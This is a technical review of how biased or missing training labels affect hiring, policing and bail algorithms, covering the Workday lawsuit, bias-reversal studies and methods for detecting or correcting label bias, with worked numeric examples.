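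The lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* has established less so far. Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled man over 40, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers who use its software. In May 2025 the court let applicants aged 40 or over pursue the age claim together, a preliminary step that Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes as having a low bar. In June 2026 the judge again refused to dismiss most of the claims, according to GPA's *[US] Judge denies Workday’s application to dismiss hiring bias allegations* (2026).

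More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and to reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's argument that it made none of the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored these applicants.

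None of these rulings decides whether the tools discriminated, or how. The plaintiffs could win a claim of disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms one group more than others, without tracing the harm to past hiring decisions. HR Dive reports that Workday disputes whether federal age discrimination law lets job applicants bring such a claim. One of the three features at issue compares a résumé with a job posting, which a tool can do without learning from hiring decisions. Another measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two different companies built the features and trained them on different data.

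Researchers could test such tools with matched applications, as Neumark and colleagues tested employers. This would show whether a tool treats equally qualified people differently. To find out whether the tool learned to do so from past decisions, they would also need its training labels and, ideally, a second version trained without them.

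## Studies in which training on biased decisions reduced bias

"Bias in, bias out" is the worry that a model trained on prejudiced decisions will repeat them. Several economists have tested this and found cases where it is wrong. In these cases, the disadvantaged group did better under the model than under the people whose decisions trained it, or better under the model than it would have if those people had been fairer. Most of these cases involve outcomes that exist only for people whom a decision-maker accepted.

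### Missing labels and wrong labels

Banks and courts also face the selective labels problem. A bank sees repayments only from people it lends to, and a court sees offences on bail only from defendants whom a judge releases. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further examples from child welfare, hiring and content moderation.

Selective labels leave the people who were turned down with no label, though every recorded label may be right, whereas with flipped labels everyone has a label but some are wrong. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on the recorded outcomes estimates how likely a person is to repay given that a loan officer approved them, which can differ from how likely that person is to repay.

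The two probabilities are the same if the loan officer used only the information on file, because approved and rejected applicants with identical files are then alike. They differ if the officer also relied on something useful that nobody wrote down, such as how an applicant answered questions. Approved applicants then repay more often than rejected ones with the same file, and the model is too optimistic about applicants in general. As with models trained only on tested patients, validation data won't reveal this. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the core difficulty as evaluating a new system on data collected under the old one. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can only narrow a model's performance to a range when the decision-maker saw unrecorded information.

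### How a model can reverse the bias

In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Rambachan and Roth (2019) model police searches. Officers search a pedestrian when the chance of finding contraband seems high enough, and biased officers require a lower chance for Black pedestrians. Officers also see things that are not recorded in the database, such as how someone behaves. A developer then trains an algorithm on the search records.

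In an invented example, police stop 100 white and 100 Black pedestrians whose recorded features are identical. In each group, 20 people behave suspiciously. Half of those 20 carry contraband, as do 10% of the other 80, so the true rate of carrying contraband is 18% in both groups. Officers search every Black pedestrian but only the white pedestrians who behave suspiciously. The table shows the rate that an algorithm would learn from each of three labels.

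| Label, and who is in the training data | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians, same standard as white | Black pedestrians, biased standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried contraband; searched people only | 50% | 50% | 18% |
| Police searched them; everyone stopped | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Police found contraband; everyone stopped, with unsearched people counted as carrying none | 10% | 10% | 18% |

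With the first label, the officers' bias makes the algorithm more lenient towards Black pedestrians, because needless searches of people who carry nothing lower the group's recorded rate. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. With the other two labels, the same bias makes the algorithm harsher, in line with the slogan.

The third label turns a selective labels problem into a flipped labels problem. Eight of the 18 white pedestrians with contraband are not searched and are recorded as carrying none, a flip rate of 44%. The same happens when hospitals record untested patients as healthy.

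In hiring, bias reduces the number of people in the disadvantaged group who get a label, but the reversal still occurs. If a manager demands more of Black applicants than of white ones with similar résumés, the few Black applicants hired will be unusually good. An algorithm trained on employees' performance will then overrate Black applicants. As the manager becomes more biased, the algorithm becomes less accurate but more favourable to Black applicants.

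Rambachan and Roth prove that these effects also hold when officers make random errors of judgement, under a condition on how the errors are distributed. But they assume that the outcome is measured without bias. If officers planted evidence on Black pedestrians or ignored what they found on white ones, the first label would be biased too. The theorem also only compares more biased officers with less biased ones, so it does not establish that the resulting algorithm is fair.

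The researchers illustrated the effect with over 350,000 searches recorded by New York's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013. They used half of the searches to estimate each person's risk from the recorded features and the officer's stated reason for the stop. In the other half, they simulated bias by erasing the results of searches below a risk threshold, which they set lower for Black pedestrians. They then trained new models without the stated reason. As the simulated bias grew, the model trained on search results placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, while the models trained on the other two labels placed more there. This confirms that the mechanism works with realistic features, but because the researchers created the bias themselves, it is not evidence that training on real police records reverses bias.

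Two studies examined algorithms using real judges' bail decisions. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found that an algorithm could reduce crime and, at the same time, the share of Black and Hispanic people among those in jail. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, tested whether an algorithm treats equally risky defendants alike. Because New York City assigns defendants to judges almost at random, they could compare strict judges with lenient ones and extrapolate to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone, for whom no labels would be missing.

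Arnold and colleagues' algorithm did not use race, yet it recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. An algorithm can discriminate in this way and still jail fewer Black defendants than judges do. The study's measure of misconduct includes rearrest, so biased policing could affect the label.

### Inconsistent recruiters

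Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, proposes another way for an algorithm to improve on biased records. Human judgement varies with mood, the weather and which recruiter picks up a file. If this variation leads biased recruiters to sometimes interview the kinds of people they usually reject, the records will contain some evidence of how good those people are.

Suppose recruiters repeatedly choose which of two types of candidate to interview. One type has a 60% chance of passing the interview and the other 30%, but the recruiters prefer the weaker type. The firm records a candidate as positive only if it made an offer, so candidates it never interviewed count as negative. An algorithm trained on these records always picks the type with the higher recorded offer rate.

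| How often recruiters pick the stronger type | Recorded offer rate, stronger type | Recorded offer rate, weaker type | Algorithm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 30% | Weaker |
| 20% of the time | 12% | 24% | Weaker |
| 40% of the time | 24% | 18% | Stronger |

The algorithm switches to choosing the stronger type once recruiters choose it more than a third of the time. Below that point, the algorithm can do worse than the recruiters. For example, when they choose the stronger type 20% of the time, the algorithm never chooses it.

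The results in the table depend on the disfavoured candidates being better. If both types had the same chance of passing, the algorithm would always pick the recruiters' favourite unless the recruiters chose completely at random. Erratic decisions therefore don't help when the groups are equally qualified, which is the case most of the flipping experiments study. They can help when an unfairly high bar has kept out people who are better than some of those the firm accepts, provided the recorded features distinguish these people.

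Labels like Cowgill's inherit bias in Rambachan and Roth's model, and Cowgill's does here too, since the stronger type's recorded rate falls as the recruiters' bias increases. But Cowgill compares the algorithm with the recruiters, and an algorithm can inherit some of their bias and still choose better than they do.

Good validation scores are a poor guide here too. The algorithm can closely match the records of perfectly consistent recruiters but improves nothing, and it fits the records badly when recruiters are erratic enough for it to learn something. Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (2019), which presents an earlier version of the theory, adds that experts may provide worse training data than less consistent judges.

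Erratic screening also cannot make up for biased interviewers. If interviewers failed more than half of the stronger candidates who deserved to pass, the algorithm would prefer the weaker type even if recruiters had chosen whom to interview by tossing a coin.

### A field experiment with software engineers

Cowgill tested the idea at a large company hiring software engineers. The company trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand past applications, using "received an offer" as the label. The algorithm then scored about 40,000 new applicants. Roughly 800 had at least a 10% predicted chance of an offer, and these were randomly assigned to either an automatic interview or the usual human screening. Neither the interviewers nor the candidates knew about the experiment.

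Human screeners would have interviewed about half of these 800 anyway. About 20% withdrew, and the remaining 30% were people whom the algorithm approved and the screeners would have rejected. This last group matters most:

- They passed the interviews 37% of the time, and were 14% more likely to pass than candidates whom both the algorithm and the screeners chose.
- They were 18% more likely to accept an offer.
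- Once hired, they were more productive by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, judged mainly by how many lines of code they added and deleted.

Cowgill reports that the algorithm increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral or previous work experience. An algorithm can help such candidates even if it marks them down, as long as human screeners marked them down more.

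The evidence on quality is strong because the extra interviews were assigned at random, but the evidence on bias is weaker. In the introduction, Cowgill attributes the gains to candidates whom recruiters had judged inconsistently, but the sections headed "Heterogeneity" and "Role of Noise" are empty in the 2020 draft. The algorithm could also only add interviews, not cancel them, so the experiment can't show whom the company would have lost if the algorithm had replaced its screeners.

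### Interviewing people to learn about them

A firm can also deliberately create variety in its records. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) used 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company interviewed about 5% of applicants and hired about 10% of those it interviewed.

Li and colleagues compared the company's recruiters with two models, both trained only on applicants who had been interviewed, with "hired" as the label. The ordinary model picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring model adds a bonus for applicants whose characteristics are rare in its training data, because its predictions for them are less certain. The bonus shrinks as results come in. Neither model ran at the company, so Li and colleagues simulated the models' choices for applications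 from 2018 and early 2019.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

The ordinary model cut the Black and Hispanic share by more than half while raising the share of women, so training on the same records can hurt one under-represented group and help another. The exploring model raised both shares and still selected far more people whom the company would hire than its recruiters did. Requiring the ordinary model to match the applicant mix gave a much worse result, with only about 10% hired. Li and colleagues suggest that the quota forced the model to pick minority applicants at fixed intervals, whether or not strong ones had just applied.

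Because of selective labels, the last column of the table is an estimate, which Li and colleagues inferred from interviewed applicants with similar files. The estimate is valid only if recruiters had no useful information beyond the file. They could check this because the company assigned applicants to screeners at random. Applicants who got past strict screeners were no more likely to be hired than those who got past lenient ones, which suggests that the recruiters had no such information.

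Random assignment also allowed a more direct test, using applicants who got an interview only because they had a lenient screener. The company hired 8.5% of those the exploring model scored in the top half and 6.3% of those it scored in the bottom half. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is smaller than its margin of error.

In a further simulation, Li and colleagues steadily raised the simulated quality of Black applicants during 2018. The exploring model detected the change quickly, but the ordinary model took much longer because it rarely selected the applicants whose outcomes would have corrected its predictions. When the researchers instead lowered the quality of a minority group's applicants, the exploring model selected far fewer of them.

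*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) emphasises that exploration is costly. A lender, for example, must make loans that may not be repaid. Exploration supplies missing labels but does not correct wrong ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that managers' prejudices may affect who gets hired after an interview. If so, more interviews would produce additional biased labels.

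### Why the results differ

These results depend on more than the choice of label. Cowgill's algorithm helped candidates whom recruiters had passed over, even though it learned from a label that should reproduce bias. Li and colleagues' ordinary model selected fewer Black and Hispanic applicants, even though it learned from a later outcome, which can reverse bias. Bias reverses only when decision-makers know something useful that is missing from the files, so that people who meet a higher standard are better than their files suggest. The recruiters in Li and colleagues' study apparently had no such knowledge.

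Disagreement between decision-makers helps because one may approve people whom another would reject, and their outcomes can then be observed. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) builds a method on such differences, though it describes the assumptions needed for an exact answer as overly strong. Where all decision-makers would reject, there are no outcomes to learn from. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes learning from the experts' agreement in such cases, provided that it reflects expertise. Learning from agreement based on shared prejudice would add biased labels to the data.

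The result also depends on whether the model can identify the group. In the flipping experiments, weak proxies shielded the disadvantaged group when errors were few, but here they can have the opposite effect. In the police example, an algorithm trained on search results without race or any proxy for it would give everyone a risk of 23%, because 28 of the 120 searches found contraband. That raises the figure for Black pedestrians from 18% and lowers it for white pedestrians from 50%. With good proxies, the reversal would remain even if race were removed. Rambachan and Roth show that with imperfect proxies, removing race can have an effect in either direction. In Li and colleagues' simulation, removing race, ethnicity and sex from the exploring model reduced the Black and Hispanic share of interviews from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' 9.4%.

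## Tests of methods that detect or correct biased labels

Random audits and extra interviews produce new labels, and a hospital that has records of illness can train a model on them instead of on costs. Developers who have only one set of records can look for statistical signs of label bias or change the training method to reduce its effect. Every such method needs an assumption about what clean labels would look like, because different combinations of true labels and bias could produce the same records.

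The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring software, to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and to take measures against them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. Ceccon and colleagues point out that the rules do not specify how providers should examine their data.

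### A measure of label bias that needs no clean labels

Ceccon and colleagues propose a measure called the separation difference. A developer trains a classifier on part of the records, scores the rest, and checks how well the scores separate recorded positives from recorded negatives. The published definition averages two differences in AUC, but it simplifies to one comparison:

separation difference = chance that an advantaged positive outscores a negative − chance that a disadvantaged positive outscores a negative

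Here "positive" and "negative" refer to the recorded labels, and half of the negatives come from each group. The measure assumes that the positives in both groups would be equally easy to tell from the negatives if the labels were correct.

In the worked example from the theory section, each group has 400 strong candidates and 600 weak ones, and labellers flip 40% of the disadvantaged group's true positives. If the classifier can tell the groups apart, the flips raise the separation difference from zero to 0.91 − 0.76 = 0.15. If the features contain no information about group membership, the separation difference stays at zero however many labels are wrong, because random flips leave the same mix of strong and weak candidates among the positives and the classifier gives them the same scores as their counterparts in the other group.

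Ceccon and colleagues tested the separation difference by flipping between 0% and 95% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. The measure rose with the flip rate on nearly every dataset but barely changed on COMPAS. Weak proxies may partly explain this, although the measure rose on Folktables, where the proxies are about as weak.

A high value does not prove label bias. If the disadvantaged group's true rates were 48% for strong candidates and 6% for weak ones, the records would be identical and the measure would still be 0.15. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that separating biased data from real group differences may be impossible, and they give no threshold above which a value is too high. For example, they report considerable label bias by marital status in the Adult data, where 45% of married people and 7% of unmarried people have high incomes. A real difference of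 that kind would also raise the measure.

### Tracing a model's mistakes to mislabelled examples

A measure for a whole group does not identify which labels are wrong. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, can help with that. They estimate how a model's error on one test example would change if one training example counted slightly more:

influence of training example *j* on test example *k* = −∇L*ₖ* · H⁻¹ · ∇L*ⱼ*

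L is the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction. ∇L is its gradient, the direction in parameter space that increases the loss fastest, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient changes with the parameters. A positive score means that giving the training example more weight would increase the test error, so a mislabelled example should tend to score high.

Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, tested influence functions on images whose labels they had flipped. They trained a network on the altered labels, collected the test images it misclassified, and averaged each training image's influence over those mistakes. The full Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters, which is too many to compute for a large network, so they approximated it.

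The first dataset contained 5,842 handwritten fours and 5,949 nines, with 20% of the nines relabelled as fours. At a threshold of 0.5, the method caught almost 90% of the relabelled images and wrongly flagged only 0.4% of the others. At those rates, about 96% of the flagged images were mislabelled.

The method worked much less well on chest X-rays, where Jørgensen and colleagues relabelled 20% of patients with fluid around the lungs as healthy. Images with flipped labels tended to have higher scores, but many correctly labelled ones scored high too. For one misclassified X-ray that the paper shows in detail, three of the ten most harmful training images had flipped labels. The researchers suggest two reasons: the network may not have learned the images well, and they had computed the Hessian for only its last layer.

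Neither test involved a demographic group, since the flips affected one class of image. The method also starts from test examples that the model gets wrong, so it needs correct test labels. If those labels were biased, a model that had copied past discrimination would appear correct about the people who were wrongly rejected, and a developer would start the search from the wrong examples.

### Reweighting the training examples

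Jiang and Nachum correct for label bias by weighting some training examples more than others, without changing any labels. They assume that the true labels satisfy a fairness requirement, such as equal rates of positive labels in both groups. They also assume that the biased labeller violates this requirement by a fixed amount but otherwise stays as close to the true labels as possible. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

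This optimisation problem has an exact solution. When the requirement is demographic parity, the labeller multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for every member of a group. A developer can undo this by making each positive in the disadvantaged group count *w* times as much as each negative. The weights are *w*/(1 + *w*) for that group's positives and 1/(1 + *w*) for its negatives, with *w* = exp(λ), and everyone else has a weight of 1/2. The following loop finds λ:

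1. Set λ to zero, so that all weights are equal, and train a classifier.
2. Subtract the overall rate of positive predictions from the disadvantaged group's rate.
3. Multiply the result by a step size and subtract it from λ. If the group's rate is too low, λ rises.
4. Recalculate the weights, retrain, and return to step 2. Jiang and Nachum used 100 rounds and a step size of 1.

In the worked example, the first classifier accepts nobody from the disadvantaged group and 20% of people overall, so λ rises to 0.2 and *w* to 1.22. The 192 recorded positives among the group's strong candidates now count as 234, more than the 208 recorded negatives, so the second classifier accepts all the strong candidates. Both groups then have the same acceptance rate, and λ stops changing.

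Jiang and Nachum prove that training with the right weights is equivalent to training on the true labels of a population with a different mix of features. The proof assumes a model of the labeller that random flips do not fit. Flipping 40% of positives divides a strong candidate's odds by 4.3 but a weak candidate's by only 1.7. The example still works because any *w* between about 1.1 and 15.7 produces the right decisions.

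The method needs each person's group and a fairness criterion that the clean labels satisfy, but not the flip rate. For demographic parity, this means assuming that the groups have equal base rates. The equal opportunity version has an additional weakness because it calculates true positive rates from the recorded labels instead of the true ones.

Jiang and Nachum tested reweighting on five standard fairness datasets. It produced the smallest fairness violation in 15 of 20 comparisons with an uncorrected model and other methods. However, they scored the models against the recorded labels, which may be biased. On the Crime data, enforcing parity raised the error rate from 11.6% to 30.1%, but nobody can tell how many of the extra "errors" were corrections of biased labels.

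They did use clean labels in one test, on handwritten digits. They changed a random 20% of the training labels to "2" and required the classifier to predict "2" for 10% of images, the correct share. Reweighting reached 97.0% accuracy, compared with 88.2% for the uncorrected model and 97.9% for one trained on the true labels. It recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, but it relied on the correct share, which an employer would not know. In Anchlia and Choi's simulation, the same method did not improve accuracy on clean labels.

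### Requiring equal true positive rates

A fairness constraint usually costs accuracy on the labels used for training. Blum and Stangl prove that an equal opportunity constraint can nevertheless lead to the best classifier on clean labels, even though the developer trains the model and checks the constraint on biased ones. (Jørgensen and colleagues cite the paper only for other fairness criteria that fail under label bias, and leave this result out.) The theorem makes these assumptions:

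- The best rule accepts the same share of each group. It may use different features for each.
- Everyone's true label has the same probability, *e*, of disagreeing with the best rule, and *e* is below one half. Together with the previous assumption, this gives the groups equal base rates.
- The advantaged group's labels are right. In the disadvantaged group, every true positive has the same chance ν of a flip, whatever the person's features.
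- The training data are unlimited.

The first half of the proof shows that the best rule satisfies the constraint on the biased labels. As the theory section explains, the positives that survive random flips are a representative sample of all the group's truly positive cases, so the best rule has the same true positive rate on the biased labels as on the correct ones.

The second half shows that no other rule with equal rates makes fewer recorded errors. Without a constraint, the classifier could fit the biased labels better by rejecting everyone in the disadvantaged group. This gives that group a true positive rate of zero, so under the constraint the classifier would also have to reject everyone in the advantaged group, where it would make many errors on correct labels. In the worked example the figures are:

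| Rule | Recorded true positive rate, advantaged | Recorded true positive rate, disadvantaged | Accuracy, biased labels | Accuracy, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept strong candidates in both groups | 84.2% | 84.2% | 80.8% | 86% |
| Accept strong candidates in the advantaged group only | 84.2% | 0% | 81.6% | 74% |
| Reject everyone | 0% | 0% | 69.6% | 62% |
| Accept everyone | 100% | 100% | 30.4% | 38% |

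The constraint rules out the second row, and the first row is the most accurate of those left.

The theorem also covers data from which some of the disadvantaged group are missing. Let *r* be the group's share of the population, and let β₊ and β₋ be the shares of its positives and negatives that remain in the data. Training under the constraint recovers the best rule if

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*e*) + *r*[(1 − *e*)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − *e*β₋] > 0

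and

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*e*) + *r*[(1 − *e*)β₋ − *e*(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0.

The first inequality means that the best rule makes fewer recorded errors than rejecting everyone, and the second that it makes fewer than accepting everyone. If nobody is missing, the second always holds and the first becomes

ν < (1 − 2*e*) / (2*r*(1 − *e*)).

This limit equals the unconstrained tipping point divided by *r*. When *e* = 0.2, an unconstrained classifier collapses above a flip rate of 37.5%. With the constraint, the limit rises to 75% if the disadvantaged group is half the population. If the group is at most 37.5% of the population, the constraint prevents collapse at any flip rate below 100%. A larger advantaged group raises the limit because its labels are correct, so rejecting everyone would cause more errors.

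The developer doesn't need to know the flip rate, but can't use biased records to check the other assumptions. Blum and Stangl ran no experiments, so their paper has no test on real clean labels.

Other constraints are less reliable. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, which label flips distort, so the best rule violates it on biased labels. Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity, but their counterexample removes half of one group's positives, which changes the share of the group that the best rule accepts. Flips alone do not change that share. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) derives conditions for recovery under demographic parity. When nobody is missing from the data, these conditions reduce to the same limit on ν as for equal opportunity.

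Blum and Stangl also analyse a simple form of reweighting that makes the two groups' weighted shares of positives equal. It works when flipped labels are the only problem, but it can fail when data are also missing. Suppose a group has 200 qualified and 600 unqualified people. Labellers mark half of the qualified people as negative, and two thirds of the unqualified people are missing from the records. The records then show 100 positives among 400 people, which is 25%, the same as the true share. If the other group's recorded share is also 25%, the reweighting changes nothing, although half of the qualified people in the first group have the wrong label.

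### How far the theorem extends

Sharma and Deshpande relax several of the theorem's assumptions. They show that *e* can vary between people, as long as it stays below a maximum that satisfies the same inequalities. The worked example needs this extension, because the best rule misclassifies 20% of strong candidates and 10% of weak ones.

In most real populations, some people have a true probability close to one half, so no such maximum exists. For these populations, Sharma and Deshpande consider a classifier that may leave doubtful cases undecided. If this classifier has equal true positive rates on the cases it decides, training under the constraint recovers its decisions on those cases. The theorem does not cover the doubtful cases.

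Another extension covers models limited to certain kinds of decision boundary. It requires that distorting the label probabilities by up to a small amount ε would not change which model is best. With flips alone, the flip rate ν must be at most ε/*r*, where *r* is the disadvantaged group's share of the population. If ε is 0.05 and the group makes up a fifth of the population, the constraint works for flip rates up to 25%. A developer with only biased labels cannot directly measure ε.

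Bias can also accumulate when data pass through several stages. If each stage flips 20% of the remaining positives, the total flip rate is 49% after three stages and 79% after seven, above the 75% limit in the worked example. Sharma and Deshpande show that repeated bias of this kind can make recovery impossible after enough stages.

All these extensions assume that flips within a group are random. That assumption fails in the earlier example of career breaks, where only strong candidates who took a break have flipped labels. The faithful rule still has equal true positive rates on the biased labels, but it is no longer the most accurate rule with equal rates. A classifier can be more accurate on those labels if it rejects everyone in the disadvantaged group who took a break and equalizes the recorded rates by rejecting one in six of the advantaged group's strong candidates.

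| Flips tied to career breaks | Accuracy, biased labels | Accuracy, clean labels | True equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful rule | 80.8% | 86% | 0 points |
| Trained without a constraint | 87.6% | 80% | 42 points |
| Trained with equal true positive rates | 85.6% | 78% | 28 points |

The constraint narrows the true gap, but only by turning away qualified people in the advantaged group. It doesn't help people who took a break, and it lowers accuracy on clean labels.

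### Correcting the loss with known flip rates

If a developer knows how often labels are wrong in each group, the loss itself can compensate. Wang and colleagues adapt the correction for ordinary label noise by Natarajan and colleagues, giving each group its own rates. As before, ν is the share of positives recorded as negative, and *a* is the share of negatives recorded as positive. Let L₊ be the penalty for a prediction if the true label is positive, and L₋ the penalty if it is negative. The corrected penalties are:

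- for a recorded positive, [(1 − *a*)L₊ − νL₋] / (1 − ν − *a*)
- for a recorded negative, [(1 − ν)L₋ − *a*L₊] / (1 − ν − *a*)

On average over the random flips, these penalties equal those the true labels would give. In the worked example, ν is 0.4 and *a* is zero in the disadvantaged group. If the original penalty for each error is 1, the corrected penalty for a recorded positive is 1.67 when the model rejects it and −0.67 when the model accepts it. The penalties for recorded negatives don't change. The group's 400 strong candidates include 192 recorded positives and 208 recorded negatives. Accepting them all gives a total penalty of 208 − 192 × 0.67 = 80, and rejecting them all gives 192 × 1.67 = 320. These totals equal the number of errors each decision would make on clean labels.

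The same calculations work on held-out data. Wang and colleagues note that a developer can therefore use the corrected loss to choose between models on a noisy validation set without relying on biased scores, provided the noise rates are correct.

If the assumed flip rates are wrong, the correction goes too far or not far enough. A developer who assumes a flip rate of ν′ when the real rate is ν accepts people whose true probability is above (1 − ν′) / (2(1 − ν)). When the real rate is 40%, assuming 20% sets the cut-off at 67%, and assuming 60% sets it at 33%. An alternative, group-weighted peer loss, needs only the sum of ν and *a* for each group. It subtracts the loss on pairs that combine one person's features with another's label, so a classifier gains less by predicting the most common label for everyone.

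Adding a fairness constraint while assuming the labels have no noise can make matters worse. Wang and colleagues prove this for two groups that are identical except that one has correct labels and the other has random errors in both directions. Some recorded positives in the noisy group are truly negative, so a useful classifier will reject many of them, and its true positive rate, measured against the recorded labels, will be lower there than in the clean group. A rule that treats both groups alike can equalize the measured rates only by accepting true negatives at the same rate as true positives, which makes it useless.

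An experiment on the Adult data came close to this. Wang and colleagues gave 30% of women wrong labels, in both directions, and trained classifiers with and without a constraint of equal true positive rates. The constraint lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 88.3% for women and from 80.4% to 73.0% for men, whose labels nobody had changed. The false positive rate for men rose from 47% to 84%. (These scores must come from clean test labels, since no classifier could match 92% of labels if a random 30% of them were wrong.)

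This result does not contradict Blum and Stangl, because the direction of the errors is different. Sharma and Deshpande give a formula that covers both cases:

recorded true positive rate = *q* × true positive rate + (1 − *q*) × false positive rate,

where *q* is the share of the group's recorded positives that are truly positive. When flips only turn positives into negatives, *q* is 1 and the recorded rate is accurate. Errors in the other direction lower *q* and distort it.

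Wang and colleagues correct the constraint as well as the loss, but their formula is different: the true rate is (1 − ν) times the recorded true positive rate plus ν times the recorded false positive rate. For the faithful rule in the worked example, this gives the disadvantaged group a true positive rate of 61%, when the real figure is 84%. The derivation assumes that a model's predictions depend only on the recorded label, not on the true one. That holds for a model that copies past decisions exactly, but a good model accepts a far larger share of the wrongly rejected people than of the rightly rejected ones. When labels are flipped in only one direction, a developer would do better to use the corrected loss without correcting the true positive rates.

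### Removing suspect labels

Filtering methods look for wrong labels and remove those examples before training the final model. Confident learning, a widely used filter, trains a first model and records the probability it assigns to each label for each person. The threshold for a label is the average probability of that label among the people who have it. If someone has one label but their probability for the other is above that other label's threshold, the filter treats their label as an error and removes the example.

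The filter can fail if the first model has already learned the bias. In the worked example, a model that uses each person's group gives strong candidates an 80% probability of a positive label in the advantaged group and 48% in the disadvantaged group. Because the threshold for predicting "positive" is 59%, the filter removes all 80 strong candidates in the advantaged group with negative labels, even though those labels are correct, but none of the 128 strong candidates in the disadvantaged group whose labels had been flipped to negative by labellers.

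Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to label bias. They train one model on each group, score everybody with both, and remove examples that either model marks as errors. In the worked example, the model trained on the advantaged group gives every strong candidate an 80% chance of a positive label, so it marks all negative labels among them as errors. This removes all 128 flipped labels among strong candidates, but also 160 correct ones, 80 in each group. The method depends on the same features meaning the same thing in both groups. Zhang and colleagues also adjust the thresholds to avoid discarding people who have correct labels but unusual features.

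The baselines were plain confident learning, Jiang and Nachum's reweighting, and the group-weighted peer loss. The table shows error rates when 40% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels are flipped, and then the gap in true positive rates between the groups, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Confident learning | Adapted version | Reweighting | Group-weighted peer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
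| Adult (income) | 21.5%, 16 | 17.5%, 9 | 17.5%, 10 | 18.7%, 11 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 32.1%, 19 | 30.1%, 16 | 41.2%, 4 | 41.4%, 8 |
| Law students (passing the bar exam) | 22.3%, 31 | 9.2%, 8 | 9.4%, 1 | 11.0%, 6 |
| Credit cards (default) | 20.3%, 2 | 18.9%, 1 | 21.4%, 2 | 20.8%, 2 |

The adapted version had the lowest error rate on all four datasets, though it only narrowly beat reweighting on two of them. Reweighting had much smaller fairness gaps on COMPAS and the law student data, although Zhang and colleagues describe the adapted version as consistently the fairest.

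The flipped labels seem to be only in the training and validation data, so the test labels are probably the original ones. The comparison does not include a model trained without correction, so it ranks the methods but does not show how much any of them helped. The adapted version needs each person's group but not the flip rate. However, its two settings were tuned on validation data that contained the same flips.

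### Changing suspect labels

Sulaiman and Roy (2025), in *GFLC*, change suspect labels instead of removing them. Their method links each person to the ten people with the most similar features, then strengthens links inside tight clusters and weakens links between clusters. Each label gets a score with three parts:

score = 0.2 × model's uncertainty + 0.6 × disagreement with neighbours + 0.2 × gain in demographic parity from changing the label

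The method changes the labels with the highest scores until each group's rate of positive labels is within 5% of the overall rate. It needs no flip rate, but it assumes the groups should have nearly equal rates and that the overall rate is already right.

The second assumption fails when flips go in one direction. In the worked example, the recorded rates are 38% and 22.8%, and the overall rate is 30.4%. The method would change 61 negatives to positives and 61 positives to negatives. Even with perfect choices, it would correct only 61 of the 152 flipped labels and add 61 new errors, because every recorded positive is right. Massaging has the same weakness, which lowered its accuracy when Legast and colleagues tested eight correction methods against clean labels.

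Sulaiman and Roy tested on clean labels, using a dataset of a million bank account applications, 1.15% of them fraudulent. They shuffled the age column so that age was unrelated to anything else, then switched the labels of some applicants aged 50 or over, both from fraud to legitimate and from legitimate to fraud. Because real fraud was so rare, most of the errors labeled legitimate applications as fraud. At a noise rate of 10%, about nine in ten of that group's fraud labels would be wrong.

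| Share of older applicants' labels flipped | AUC, graph-based method | AUC, earlier relabelling method |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.874 | 0.813 |
| 10% | 0.843 | 0.783 |
| 20% | 0.799 | 0.752 |

The comparison favours the new method because its figures come from one chosen group of settings, while the other method's figures are averages over 50 random groups. Shuffling also removed every proxy for age, so the test is weak evidence of how the methods perform on data in which other features reveal the group.

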